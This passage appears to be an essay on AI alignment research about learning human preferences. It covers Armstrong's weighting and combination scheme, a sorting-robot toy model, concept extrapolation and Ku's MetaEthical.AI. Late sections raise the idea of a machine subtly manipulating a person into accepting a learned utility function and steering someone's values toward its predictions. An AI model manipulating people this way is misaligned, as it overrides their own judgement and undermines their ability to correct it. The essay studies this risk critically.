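Armstrong makes a normative assumption when he treats these comparisons as what a person wants. He could instead have chosen the person's actions, or what they would say after a year of thought, and no data would have proved him wrong. His choice does get around the result that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, because we can reject the theory that Tom hates cake if his brain represents eating it as better than leaving it.

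Armstrong trusts mental models because people who lie about what they want usually know that they are saying one thing and thinking another. I find this convincing for lies but less so for habits. Ruth may open her app without comparing that with anything else. She may also make one comparison at ten at night and the opposite one at breakfast, and the procedure has to count both.

The agenda counts some attitudes that people would rather not have. Armstrong suggests treating an automatic fear of flying as a subconscious partial preference, even if the person wishes they weren't afraid. He admits that such cases are tricky. Someone on a roller coaster doesn't want the fear to cripple them, but doesn't want the ride to feel perfectly safe either.

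### What the thoughts refer to

To act on the thought "I wish I was rich", a machine has to know which brain activity stands for "I" and which for "rich". Philosophers call this the *symbol grounding problem*. Armstrong would test each guess by how well it predicts when the activity occurs. If a researcher guesses that a pattern of brain activity means hunger, but it appears only when the person is having sex, the guess is wrong, and a better guess is that the pattern relates to sex.

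Each concept also has a *web of connotations*, the other things that usually go with it. People who want "natural" products often assume that natural things are healthy, traditional and non-polluting. These connotations still make sense in situations where "natural" no longer does, so a machine could use them to extend the preference to those situations. The main risk at this step is overfitting, because a researcher who searches through enough complicated brain patterns will find one that matches almost anything.

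Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that finding people's mental models is the most important part of the project, though critics have commented more on how he combines them. He expected this to require neuroscience, perhaps with volunteers writing down their thoughts while researchers recorded their brain activity. Until then, researchers can use what people say as a proxy for what they think when people have little reason to lie.

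In practice, a first attempt would rely on surveys and interviews like those companies and researchers already use. Armstrong adds an explanation of why such methods fail. A survey fails when a person's answer differs from their mental model, and inferring preferences from choices fails when people are less rational than assumed. He argues that a machine with this explanation could recognise new kinds of failure, which a machine with only a list of known failures could not.

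### Short questions

At any moment a person has only a few comparisons in mind, far too few to define a utility function. Questions can bring out more, but they can also create preferences the person didn't have before, and a long conversation can create strong ones. Armstrong therefore uses *one-step hypotheticals*, brief descriptions of a situation that bring out a single comparison. For example, he allows "Imagine that you and your family are in space" but not a lengthy description that might sway the person.

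The full definition involves millions of answers that a person would give if asked. Nobody would ask most of these questions out loud, and an ideal machine would instead predict the answers from a model of the person's brain. Predicting an answer can't influence anyone, though the prediction can be wrong.

*Simple and composite partial preferences* includes an example based on the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, which threatened a relic said to be part of the True Cross. In the example, ten firefighters could save the relic, with a 10% chance that all of them would die. A person deciding whether to send them might think about faith, history, the expected loss of one life, and whether firefighters accept such risks when they take the job. Armstrong calls the resulting verdict *composite*, and wants to separate it from the simple preferences that went into it.

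Many meta-preferences are also conditional. *Conditional meta-preferences* gives the example of wanting to believe a philosophical position if somebody offers a very convincing argument for it. Taken literally, this preference would allow the kind of influence that short questions prevent, because a clever machine can produce convincing arguments for many positions. Armstrong accepts a conditional preference only if a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person would meet its condition.

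He later allowed for longer exchanges. In *Toy model 6 rationality and partial preferences*, someone explains to a person that two of their preferences conflict and asks the person to decide between them. The exchange could be extended into a hypothetical conversation with more arguments and evidence. The machine would look at how the person's verdict varies across many versions of that conversation. If Ruth nearly always decided against gossip after hearing most of the relevant arguments, that would be a strong candidate for her rational view. If her verdict depended on which argument came first, the preference would count as much weaker.

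This is like interviewing Ruth twice with opposite suggestions, but with thousands of imaginary interviews. It is a good test of whether her view is stable, but it would need an extremely accurate model of Ruth herself, not just of people who behave like her.

### Weighing and combining

Armstrong weights each partial preference by its strength. He gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because people's concepts may break down there. The reduction applies even when someone feels completely certain about such a case.

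Machine learning would then group similar preferences and extend them. Armstrong's example is a fear of being mugged, which could become a general aversion to pain, violence and theft in any possible world. He thinks most contradictions would disappear at this stage because people's desires are rarely exact opposites. For example, a kind person with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

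At first Armstrong planned to turn each preference into its own utility function, multiply it by its weight, and add up the results. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* explains why this fails. Suppose Omar prefers song A to B and C, and song B to C, D and E, all with a weight of 1. Under plain addition, a song gains half a point for each comparison it wins and loses half a point for each one it loses. A wins twice and scores 1. B wins three times and loses once, so it also scores 1, even though Omar has said he prefers A to B. If he also preferred B to a sixth song, B would score 1.5 and rank above A.

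The replacement treats each preference as a request for a particular gap between two scores. If Omar prefers A to B with a weight of 1, the rule tries to put A one point above B. When it can't meet every request, it chooses the scores that minimise the total conflict, which Armstrong calls *energy*:

energy = sum over all preferences of weight × (gap between the two scores − weight)²

The weight appears twice because it sets both how large the gap should be and how much it matters if the rule misses that size.

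| Song | Plain addition | Least energy (B fixed at 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −0.67 |
| D | −0.5 | −1 |
| E | −0.5 | −1 |

A now ranks above B. The gap between A and C is 1.33, a compromise between the 1 that Omar asked for directly and the 2 that his other two comparisons imply.

The rule works only for items connected by a chain of comparisons. If nothing connects two groups, Armstrong gives both the same average score. A commenter on *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, which had the same feature, described how this could fail. One of a person's preferences might compare worlds where everyone has food and shelter, and another might compare worlds of extreme poverty. The function would then rate the poor worlds as highly, on average, as the comfortable ones. Asking the person to compare the two groups directly would fix this case, but the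 system would first have to detect that the comparison is missing.

### Why he wants a utility function

Human preferences are not much like a utility function, and Armstrong doesn't claim they are. His main argument for using one is that it is stable. Suppose someone prefers cherry pie to chocolate mousse, maple pie to cherry pie, and mousse to maple pie. Other people can lead them around this cycle, perhaps charging for each swap. Most people would notice and stop, but where they stopped would depend on which dessert they were offered first. Armstrong expects pressures like this to make people more consistent, especially once they can alter their own minds, so he would rather choose the final form of their preferences deliberately than leave it to the order of events.

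Armstrong adds that a utility function can be as complicated as we like. It can represent a strict moral code, for example, by giving 1 to any future in which the person obeys every rule and 0 to all the others. This answers the objection that utility functions are too simple for human values. But it makes stability a weaker reason to use one, since a function complicated enough to respect a person's changes of mind would let their behaviour keep changing too. Another problem for the agenda is whether people should want their values fixed at all.

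### How meta-preferences change the result

A meta-preference can raise or lower the weights of the preferences below it. Suppose Ruth enjoys gossip with a weight of 5 and wishes she didn't with a weight of 2. Under the simple rule in Armstrong's worked example, the wish reduces the weight of her enjoyment from 5 to 3. A machine would still show her gossip, though less readily. If the wish had a weight of 6, the weight of her enjoyment would drop to 0, since weights can't be negative, and the enjoyment would no longer count.

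So a strong ordinary preference can outweigh a weak meta-preference. Armstrong thinks this is right, because a vague desire to live up to some formal standard shouldn't override someone's love for a particular person. Stanovich similarly refuses to treat the highest level as the true self. But Armstrong's method also requires someone to measure the strength of Ruth's wish and her enjoyment on the same scale, which is much harder than establishing that she has both.

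Lowering the weight on Ruth's taste reduces how far a machine should serve it, but doesn't change the taste itself, which she wants to lose altogether. Armstrong's function can count this wish too, because it ranks states of the person as well as states of the world. But a system that used her wish both to lower the weight and to rank her own states would have to avoid counting it twice.

Meta-preferences can also change the procedure itself. By default, Armstrong doesn't favour long-term preferences over short-term ones, so Tom's wish to be thin doesn't automatically outweigh his wish to eat the slice of cake in front of him. But many people want their long-term preferences to come first, and if Tom does, the procedure should give his more weight. A philosopher might want to give extra weight to higher-order preferences in general, or to simple preferences.

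Armstrong allows such a preference only if it is about the method, like "give simple preferences extra weight", which is an instruction the procedure can follow. He rules out "the final function should be simple" because it specifies the result without saying how to reach it.

Armstrong extends the principle to reasoning. In *Toy model 6 rationality and partial preferences*, the preferences a person reaches by rational argument dominate their other preferences only if the person puts great weight on their own rationality. Real people don't always change their views just because they can't find the flaw in an argument, and Armstrong doesn't want them to, particularly if they aren't very good at arguing.

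Each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it, so a machine can work from the top down. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a sympathetic response, summarises the method as sorting the preferences by level, combining the highest level first, and updating the procedure before moving down. Suppose Ruth also thinks, with a weight of 1, that she shouldn't let guilt she picked up from her sister decide what she likes.

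| Level | Preference | Weight at first | Weight after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Don't be ruled by borrowed guilt | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Stop enjoying gossip | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | Watch gossip | 5 | 4 |

A machine that started at the bottom would reduce her enjoyment to 3 before it lowered the weight of her guilt. If two meta-preferences each tried to weaken the other, neither would be at the top, and the result would depend on which one the machine applied first. Armstrong leaves such loops out of the standard procedure.

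### The sorting robot

*Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure for an imaginary robot. The robot stands in a room with four bins and a conveyor belt that carries red cubes and blue eggs past it for a thousand time steps. Armstrong supposes it was trained sloppily, so its preferences overlap and don't quite agree. It gives slightly different answers when the same question is worded differently, so each preference has an average weight and a standard deviation.

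These are the average weights for the main preferences:

| The robot prefers | Red cube | Blue egg |
|---|---|---|
| The right bin to the wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| The right bin to the floor | 12 | 9 |
| The floor to the wrong bin | 12 | 9 |

The red cube's weights conflict. The second and third rows imply that the right bin is 24 better than the wrong one, but the first row says 20. To find the compromise, set the floor at 0. The second and third weights are equal, so the right bin gets some score x and the wrong bin gets −x. The energy is then

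20 × (2x − 20)² + 12 × (x − 12)² + 12 × (x − 12)²

This is smallest when 208x = 2,176, so x is about 10.46. The robot gets 10.46 for putting a red cube in the right bin and loses 10.46 for putting it in the wrong one. The same calculation for a blue egg gives 8.60.

The robot also has two weak preferences about the conveyor belt. It would rather have a red cube on the floor than on the belt, and it dislikes any object moving a step along the belt towards the exit. Each preference is 3 points weaker for eggs than for cubes, so the robot has no preference between an egg on the floor and an egg on the belt.

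The procedure now makes the mistake the commenter worried about. Nothing connects eggs on the belt with eggs anywhere else, so both groups get the same average score of 0. Eggs near the exit score below the average, so eggs at the start of the belt must score above it. The function therefore gives a positive value to having an egg at the start of the belt, although nothing in the robot's preferences suggests this is good. Armstrong calls these values very odd and says that common sense would never make them positive.

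Armstrong then gives the robot a fairly weak meta-preference that only preferences involving the bins should matter. It still removes every conveyor-belt term, including some larger than its own weight, because a meta-preference acts on the weights that go into the calculation, and both belt preferences have very low weights. The larger terms came from adding up a small dislike over several steps of the belt.

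The example shows how a meta-preference can remove odd scores from a utility function. It isn't evidence that people's meta-preferences would do the same, because Armstrong invented both the robot and the meta-preference, without which the robot would have kept the odd scores.

Another meta-preference, with a weight of 1, says that the robot should treat cubes and eggs symmetrically. It moves each cube weight down by 1 and each egg weight up by 1. Recalculating the scores with these weights gives the last row below:

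| | Red cube | Blue egg |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 19 | 18 |
| Right bin over floor | 11 | 10 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 11 | 10 |
| Score for the right bin | 9.84 | 9.22 |

The two scores are closer but still unequal. The meta-preference would have needed a weight of 1.5 to make them the same.

The last meta-preference is about the procedure. It reduces each weight by its standard deviation, so that preferences the robot expresses inconsistently count for less. Suppose the standard deviations for a red cube are 3, 1 and 1. The weights fall from 19, 11 and 11 to 16, 10 and 10, and the score for the right bin falls from 9.84 to 8.48. Armstrong then mixes this cautious function with the ordinary one. A plausible reconstruction of his formula is a weighted average:

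final function = (d × ordinary function + w × cautious function) / (d + w)

Here *w* is the weight of the meta-preference and *d* is a default weight for the standard procedure. If *w* is 1 and *d* is 3, the final score for a red cube is 9.50. Armstrong points out that *d* is critical, but nothing in the robot's preferences determines it. The designers have to decide how strongly a person must feel to change the method.

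### Two robots and a purple cube

Armstrong also considers preferences about oneself. He puts a second robot in the room and asks the first whether it matters which of them does the sorting. Before they start, it says no, so the function should add the two robots' results. Partway through, it turns out to care about keeping up with the other robot, and its behaviour fits a function close to the smaller of the two results. If it has scored 40 and the other robot 100, it cares a great deal about another 10 points for itself and hardly at all about another 10 for the other robot.

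The procedure has to choose between what the robot predicted it would feel and what it would later feel. If the robot has a strong meta-preference for using its future estimates, Armstrong uses those estimates, even though the robot mispredicts them. This seems reasonable for a robot that misjudged its own competitiveness, but it would be riskier for Ruth, because her future feelings may depend on what her app shows her.

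Purple cubes and purple eggs then start to arrive. The robot might ignore them, treat each one as partly red or partly blue, or use the two spare bins for them. Its preferences don't settle which is right, so the answer depends on how machine learning extends its concepts, on the designers' defaults, or on its meta-preferences. A purple object with 20 flat faces is even harder to classify. Its colour is exactly halfway between red and blue, so the robot goes by its next strongest association, sharp edges, and treats the object as more like a cube, though a robot with different associations might have called it an egg.

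Finally, objects appear that look like neither cubes nor eggs. Some are alive, and some float in the air. The robot can press a button to stop them from coming. If it cares only about the bins, it has no reason to press the button, because it can ignore these objects. If it also cares about what leaves on the belt, it might press the button in case some of the objects count as cubes. So the meta-preference that removed the odd belt terms also removed the robot's reason to be cautious.

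The example begins after most of the difficult work is done. Armstrong assumes that the robot's symbols have clear meanings and that its preferences come with numbers attached. He also declares, without demonstrating it, that an algorithm would recognise unimportant differences as noise, and says this part of the example would benefit most from a real machine-learning system. A commenter on *Full toy model for preference learning* raised the related problem that people find it hard to use one scale for things whose value differs by several orders of magnitude, and may not know they have this difficulty. For Ruth, this could affect the comparison that matters, between how much she enjoys a clip and how much she minds enjoying it.

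### Would a rough version be good enough?

Nobody could compute the full function for a real person, because it depends on millions of hypothetical answers. Armstrong argues that a crude approximation would still avoid disasters. His example of a disaster is a machine that learns that people dislike pain, notices that relationships can be painful, and ends all meaningful human contact. Since we can see at once that most people's preferences rule this out, he says, a very intelligent machine can see it too, and will avoid that outcome if it is trying to approximate the function.

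Armstrong makes a related point about small errors in comments to the Future of Life Institute. Utilitarians disagree about whether to maximise total happiness or average happiness. A powerful machine that gave the two views equal weight might build a very different future from one that weighted them 45 to 55. Each future would be bad by the exact standards of the other machine. But someone who holds both views holds them only roughly, and would find the two futures about equally good.

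A commenter on the agenda asked how the machine's intelligence could help if people built the procedure separately and then gave the machine its result. Armstrong explained that the machine would receive the function's definition and try to approximate the function. The commenter took this to mean that if the ideal procedure captures what we care about, a smart machine's approximation shouldn't have flaws that a person could easily spot. The commenter then asked how anyone could be confident that the ideal procedure does capture it, and how to make a machine aim at that procedure. Armstrong pointed to other parts of the agenda and said both questions needed more research.

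I think the argument is fairly good on those terms, though it sets a low standard. A machine could avoid every obvious catastrophe and still show Ruth gossip each evening for the rest of her life. The weights on her wish and her enjoyment differ by a few points, and a rough approximation is most likely to get such small differences wrong.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, objected to an earlier step. Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should already be able to extend partial preferences to all possible worlds. Dai values positive conscious experiences, but has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. That is a very hard philosophical problem, and Dai didn't see how standard machine learning could solve it. Dai suggested studying what people do when they do philosophy, and then perhaps teaching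 a machine to do it.

Armstrong replied that the problem belonged to symbol grounding, where the machine works out what a person's concepts refer to. He agreed that machine learning couldn't yet solve it.

The reply moves the difficulty to another step without reducing it. Armstrong's method grounds concepts by prediction within normal human experience. It can show that a pattern in Dai's brain is associated with people who are smiling, talking or in pain, but not whether the same concept ought to cover a computer program, because Dai doesn't know that either. The robot could find a next-best association for a purple object because little depended on the answer.

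Armstrong's fallback is to avoid situations where people's concepts break down. He gives the example of somebody breeding a race of people who strongly want to be slaves but don't enjoy it. We normally object to slavery because it involves both coercion and suffering, but these people would suffer without being coerced. He thinks large losses are more likely than large gains in such situations, so the utility function should slightly penalize futures that lead to them. This is sensible for a cautious machine, but it doesn't answer Dai's question, and it would mean giving up some good futures along with the bad ones.

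In 2019, Armstrong estimated a little over a 10% chance that his agenda would lead to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches.

### From the agenda to concept extrapolation

The sorting robot is a calculation on paper. Armstrong's other test was informal, and he ran it on himself by trying to rank the Star Wars films through comparisons with each other. He thought *Revenge of the Sith* was decent and wanted to put it fairly high, but it lost every direct comparison with a film from outside the prequel trilogy. He concluded that his ranking hadn't existed until he made it and could have come out differently. If even a ranking of nine or ten films is like this, many of Ruth's preferences probably are too.

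By 2022 Armstrong had moved to the company Aligned AI and was concentrating on the problem that the purple cubes raise. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, explains the new work. *Model splintering* happens when the concepts behind a goal stop fitting the world. *Concept extrapolation* means extending those concepts sensibly to the new situation. Armstrong's favourite historical example is the path from the declaration that all men are created equal to votes for women. The people who wrote the declaration didn't intend women to vote, but he sees a fairly straight line from one to the other.

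Armstrong's team began with pictures in which every smiling face had the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face had "sad". These pictures don't determine whether a system trained on them should classify the expression or the word. The system later receives smiling faces with "sad" written on them. The team published a benchmark that tests whether a system can detect this mismatch and produce more than one candidate for its original goal.

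Another task used images of handwritten digits, with one digit above another. Two zeros counted as "zero" and two ones as "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but a computer could use any curve of either digit, so there are hundreds of possible features. Which ones are useful depends on which vary independently in new, unlabelled images. A system that sees many images with a zero above a one learns to separate top from bottom, but it learns a different division if it sees images in which the left half of a digit has changed. Armstrong said his team could do this with fairly standard training methods, and planned to extend the work to systems that learn by acting.

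This resembles Ruth's problem. Gossip and cruelty nearly always appear together in her feed, as the smile and the word did in the pictures, until a friendly interview separates them. A system that detected the split could ask her which of the two she minds, whereas one that treated "gossip" as a single thing would have no reason to ask. The first system would still need her answer, because her feed alone, like the pictures, doesn't show which candidate is right.

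When several extensions of a value seem possible, Armstrong suggests combining them cautiously, for example by adding their logarithms. If two candidates each score a future at 50, the natural logarithms add up to about 7.8. If one scores a future at 99 and the other scores it at 1, they add up to only 4.6, so the balanced future ranks higher. The method doesn't work when two candidates are exact opposites, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, imagined a preference for a high bank balance that flips to a low one on some arbitrary date. Armstrong would ignore such a possibility unless something in the person's life pointed to it.

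The later work gives meta-preferences a less definite role. In 2019 Armstrong's default was to apply them from the top level down, but in his AXRP interview he lists several ways to extend a person's values. One is to extend their ordinary preferences first and then fit the result to their meta-preferences. Another is to start with the meta-preferences and bring the ordinary ones into line. He says that nobody really knows which will work better, and that some may fail immediately. Others still sort preferences into levels but don't use his weights. Kanwal and Tran, for instance, don't try to add their layers up.

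## What decides between meta-preferences that conflict, form loops or are mistaken?

Martin loves to dance, but he grew up in a church that forbade it and wishes he didn't love it. Ruth loves to gossip and also wishes she didn't. In both cases a meta-preference opposes an ordinary preference, so a rule that considers only the level of each preference must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would be glad if a machine helped Ruth lose her taste for gossip, and sorry if it helped Martin lose his love of dancing. Armstrong's 2019 procedure weighs the meta-preference against the ordinary preference, but only the meta-preference can reduce the other's weight, and this asymmetry needs a justification.

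### Why should the wish win?

Frankfurt thought that a second-order volition makes one of a person's desires more truly their own. In *Free Agency*, the philosopher Gary Watson (1975) objected that a second-order volition is itself only a desire. Bringing it into a conflict adds another desire without explaining why that one should prevail. Frankfurt's wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires moves him, and Watson asked why someone couldn't be just as indifferent about second-order desires. Martin might wish he didn't love dancing, yet not care whether that wish prevails. A third-order desire wouldn't help, because he might not care about that one either.

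Frankfurt had seen this difficulty, and answered that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire, after which no question remains at any higher level. Watson called this arbitrary if it means only that the person refuses to go on. He also argued that if commitment is what matters, the levels are unnecessary, because people can commit directly to a course of action. He thought they usually do, by asking what is most worth doing rather than which of their desires they would like to act on. If Ruth judges that being kind matters more than an amusing evening, that judgement also gives her a reason to want not to act on her taste for gossip, and her wish gets its authority from the judgement.

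Watson therefore separates wanting from valuing. A person's values are the principles and aims that they would say, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, make up a good and defensible life. Appetites, passions and guilt can move people whatever their values are. In one of his examples, a person raised to believe that divorce is always wrong sees no reason to stay married but still recoils from divorce, and may feel guilty at the thought of it and call it "wicked". Watson classes this feeling with hunger and anger because it persists without the person's agreement.

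If Martin sees nothing wrong with dancing when he thinks about it calmly, his shame is of this kind and deserves no special authority. But he may still believe what the church taught him. Watson compares a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil with a celibate who thinks sex is good but a life without it better. The celibate gives up something he values, so his desire has a positive weight but is outweighed. The other man sees no loss in abstaining, so his desire has a weight of zero.

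Watson's test counts that man's judgement against sex as one of his values, even if he learned it as a child and has never heard a good argument against it. The test excludes Martin's shame from his values only if he no longer thinks it is justified.

It would also be hard for a machine to apply. Watson admits that behaviour doesn't easily distinguish valuing from wanting, since people tend to pursue what they value. He also notes that a strong desire can, while it lasts, change what someone sincerely calls worthwhile. And he concedes that it is something of a fiction that everyone has a worked-out conception of the good life. A system trying to identify Martin's conception might therefore find very little.

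### Weights that act on one another

In 2018, a year before his agenda, Armstrong proposed a scheme in which a value's level doesn't give it priority over other values. Each value is a statement the person might accept, such as "I like eating bacon", with a weight from 0 to 100. A value can also endorse or oppose outcomes and other values, with a strength between −1 and 1.

Opposing a value differs from wanting its opposite. "I don't want to care about my weight" opposes both the desire to be thin and the desire to be fat. It can reduce the importance of being thin to zero, but it can't create a desire to be fat. Similarly, Ruth wants gossip to stop appealing to her but has no wish to find it painful.

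Since any value can refer to any other, loops are possible. Armstrong deals with them in three steps:

1. Put all the values in some order.
2. Adjust each value's weight using only the values that come before it, at their own adjusted weights, and never let a weight fall below zero.
3. Do the same for every possible order, and take the average.

His example is a person who likes bacon, wants to stay slim, and thinks that short-term values matter less. He gave no weights, so the ones here are only illustrative: 60 for bacon, 55 for slimness, and 20 for the short-term rule, which fully opposes bacon. The three values can come in six orders, and the short-term rule comes before bacon in three of them.

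| Value | Weight at first | Rule before bacon (3 orders) | Bacon before rule (3 orders) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I like eating bacon | 60 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| I want to keep slim | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Short-term values matter less | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the person must either always eat bacon or never eat it, always eating it scores 50 and never eating it scores 55, so slimness wins. Without the third value, bacon would have won by 60 to 55. A compromise, such as eating bacon only on Sundays, might score higher than either option.

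Averaging also halves the effect of the short-term rule, even though this example contains no loop, because half the orders apply the rule too late. Applying it first, as the 2019 procedure would, reduces bacon to 40. If bacon had started at 70, averaging would have left it at 60, above slimness, but the 2019 procedure would have cut it to 50, below slimness.

A single opposing value, however strong, also can't push another below half its starting weight. If the short-term rule had a weight of 100, it would reduce bacon to 0 in three orders and leave it at 60 in the other three, for an average of 30. This limit would keep one inherited rule from erasing Martin's dancing, but it would also protect a taste that Ruth wants to lose.

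The limit applies only when one value opposes another, so a value that opposes an outcome directly counts in full. At the same weight, "Cheap pleasures matter less" would therefore have half the force of "I don't want to care about gossip", although Ruth might mean the same thing by both.

Now suppose that Ruth has two meta-preferences that oppose each other. The first, with a weight of 30, is that easy pleasures should count for less. The second, with a weight of 20, is that guilt she picked up from other people should count for less. She suspects that the first comes from this guilt, and that the second is an easy way of letting herself off.

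| Value | Weight at first | First value applied first | Second value applied first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap pleasures matter less | 30 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Borrowed guilt matters less | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The method gives an answer without anyone having to decide which thought is the higher one. A commenter suggested another approach, in effect adjusting all the weights at once and repeating until they settle. With these numbers they settle at 30 and 0, so the weaker thought ends up with no weight. If both had started at 20, they would alternate between 0 and 20 forever, because each would reduce the other to 0 and both would then return to 20. The averaging method would give them 10 each.

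Ruth's preferences give no reason to choose one rule over the other. Armstrong wrote that the mathematics of the averaging held "no real insight". The method always produces a result, but how much Ruth's second thought counts depends on which rule the designer chooses.

### Values that rest on a mistake

The 2018 scheme uses the weights people would give their values in the future as well as those they give today. Each day counts 999/1000 as much as the day before, so a weight given two years from now counts about half as much as one given today.

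Armstrong uses this to correct several kinds of error. Someone may want to be slim because they expect slimness to make them happy or healthy. If a machine can predict that they would become slim and feel no better, it should give the preference for slimness a low weight and the preference for happiness a high one. It can also predict that a person will soon give up dieting and come to accept their weaknesses, and give the preference for slimness less weight for that reason. The second correction is more doubtful, because a person who gives up may have learned something about what they value or may only have failed.

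False beliefs are harder to deal with, because people who give one up can repair the values that depended on it in different ways. In Armstrong's example, a person thinks that eating pigs is fine because pigs have no souls, but that defiling the human body with liposuction is wrong. If they stop believing in souls, they might decide that what matters is the capacity to think and suffer, and stop eating pigs. They might instead decide that no alteration to the body can defile it, or keep both of their old rules and defend them as natural and traditional. The machine is supposed to work out which of these the person would choose.

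But the opinion people form may depend on how an issue is described to them. Armstrong supposes that a person with no view on liposuction would oppose it after a description beginning "lazy people can cheat by…", and accept it after one beginning "efficient people can optimise by…". He would therefore count only futures in which people form an opinion naturally, without undue influence from the machine. He called it vitally important to define those futures, but hadn't yet found a definition.

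Even without a machine, influence is hard to exclude. *Conditional meta-preferences* gives the example of someone who would want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but would want to drop it if most of their friends did. If Martin is like this, he will stay ashamed of dancing in his home town but lose his shame within a year of moving to a city, and both outcomes are natural. Learning the truth may remove his shame in either place if it rests on a false belief, such as that dancing makes people ill, but facts can't correct it if it doesn't rest on a factual claim.

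### People who refuse the answer

Armstrong lists several values that don't fit the scheme at all, but doesn't solve the problems they raise. One is the wish for purity, which he illustrates with utilitarians who would much rather follow their theory completely than 99.99% of the way. Averaging doesn't help them, because giving even a tiny weight to anything else spoils the result.

Using predictions creates another problem. Suppose a machine predicts that Ruth will in future give some value a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability, so it uses the average, 5. Whichever weight she ends up giving it, the machine will be using a weight she doesn't hold. If she also wants, reasonably, her values to agree with the machine's account of them, the machine has an incentive to steer her towards 5. This is another way the manipulation of meta-preferences that Ashton and Franklin feared could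 arise.

The most common case is a person who dislikes being told what they want. For example, a machine tells Ruth what her true values are, and she denies that they are hers. In 2019 Armstrong wrote that almost everyone has a weak preference of this kind. If someone would object equally to every possible answer, he thought designers might as well ignore the objection, because it doesn't favour one answer over another. If they would object to some answers more than others, the machine can look for one they mind less.

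He also suggested letting people help build the function so that they feel it is theirs. He wondered, too, whether a machine with a fairly safe function might subtly manipulate a person into accepting it. A commenter asked why the machine shouldn't instead let people change the function when they object, and warned that anyone who discovered the manipulation would rebel more and trust the machine less. The commenter's argument is stronger, because Ruth's refusal may be contrariness but may also be the only sign that the machine has made a mistake.

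A cruel person presents a different problem because, as Armstrong concedes, the procedure can succeed with them and still do harm. If someone cares about trees because they mistakenly believe that trees think, the procedure makes that concern conditional on trees thinking. But if a person is bigoted or selfish, their utility function is too. Armstrong would remove preferences for harming others before combining different people's functions. Within one person's function, a meta-preference can make matters worse. For example, a man might pity his neighbours of another religion but be ashamed of the pity because he thinks it weak. A procedure that gives authority to higher-order wishes would help him lose his better feelings.

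### Reasoning better by one's own standards

June Ku, a programmer with a background in academic philosophy, proposed in 2019 to find a person's values in how that person decides what to value. Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces MetaEthical.AI, a set of definitions in computer code for calculating an ethical goal for a machine. The code assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of every adult brain in it. Ku aimed to turn the philosophical problems into engineering problems to be solved later.

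The first task is to find the *decision algorithm* that a brain implements, meaning the beliefs, preferences and rules of choice that its physical activity amounts to. Suppose a program simulates Ruth's brain. It could translate the brain's present state into beliefs and preferences, then calculate what someone with them would choose. It could also run the simulation and translate the result into a choice. If the translation is right, the two choices always match.

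Many translations could pass this test, just as Tom's cake-eating fitted many explanations. A later outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, lists further requirements. The translation should give a much shorter description of how the brain works, while explaining as much of its activity as possible. The beliefs should be coherent, and the choices should serve the preferences. These requirements are normative assumptions that favour a charitable reading of people, so a translation in which Tom hates cake and always eats it by mistake would do badly.

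People also decide what to value and how to make decisions, and Ku calls the standards they use *higher-order* criteria. When Ruth wonders whether to keep a taste, she may ask whether it makes her unkind and whether she would think the same after hearing the other side. Her rational values are the ones she would reach if she satisfied her own criteria better than she does now.

Ku had hoped to extract these criteria from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for that. The final version simulates every possible way a person could go on from here and combines the values they end up with. A future counts for more if the person decided better by their own criteria, if they are still recognisably the same person, and if that future is likely. Ku's outline doesn't give numbers. Here are some invented ones for Ruth, assuming that the three factors multiply:

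| What happens to Ruth | Meets her own criteria | Still herself | Likelihood | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks hard about gossip and keeps her wish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.216 | 55% |
| A friend persuades her that the wish is snobbery | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.144 | 37% |
| Her app wears the wish away with charming clips | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 | 8% |

The most likely future has the least influence, because Ruth reaches it without using her own standards. This is attractive because the proposal comes closer than the earlier ones to explaining why the friend's argument should count and the app's clips shouldn't, even though both leave Ruth content with gossip.

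A rule for combining different people's interests then merges the values from all these futures, and later those of everyone alive. A commenter noticed that the rule only ranked outcomes from best to worst, so it couldn't choose between a guaranteed middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and planned to have the rule rank gambles as well.

Other readers doubted that anyone knew how to do some of the steps, such as mapping a brain to its rational values. Ku replied that only one component was strictly uncomputable, the exact measure of Kolmogorov complexity, and that an approximation could replace it. The rest would run on a computer in principle, though Ku joked about how many times over the running time might be exponential. One critic compared the scheme, as Ku had, to AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfectly intelligent agent that no real computer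 could run, and thought it might be useful as an ideal in the same way. It is more precise than most ideals, but nobody can check it against a real person.

The longest dispute was over Ku's proposal to exclude *distortions*, which are changes in a person's values that come from noise, bias or mere association. A critic asked how anyone could identify them, since what one person calls bias may be taste to someone else, and thought that much of people's individuality comes from what Ku would call distortions. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order criteria, and that removing distortions wouldn't make everyone the same because people have different criteria. Even two people who shared a criterion could reach different values if the criterion took account of where each of them started.

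That definition is clear, and it brings back Watson's question about what gives the criteria their authority. Ku doesn't count a criterion as a distortion even if the person ends up rejecting it. It is more like a reason that the person's other criteria can overrule. If Martin decides what to value by asking what his church would say, and has no standard that conflicts with this, then reasoning better by his own standards means obeying the church more exactly. He might argue himself out of his shame only if he already has another standard, such as caring about evidence or about whether a rule does anyone any good.

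### Modelling people as they want to be modelled

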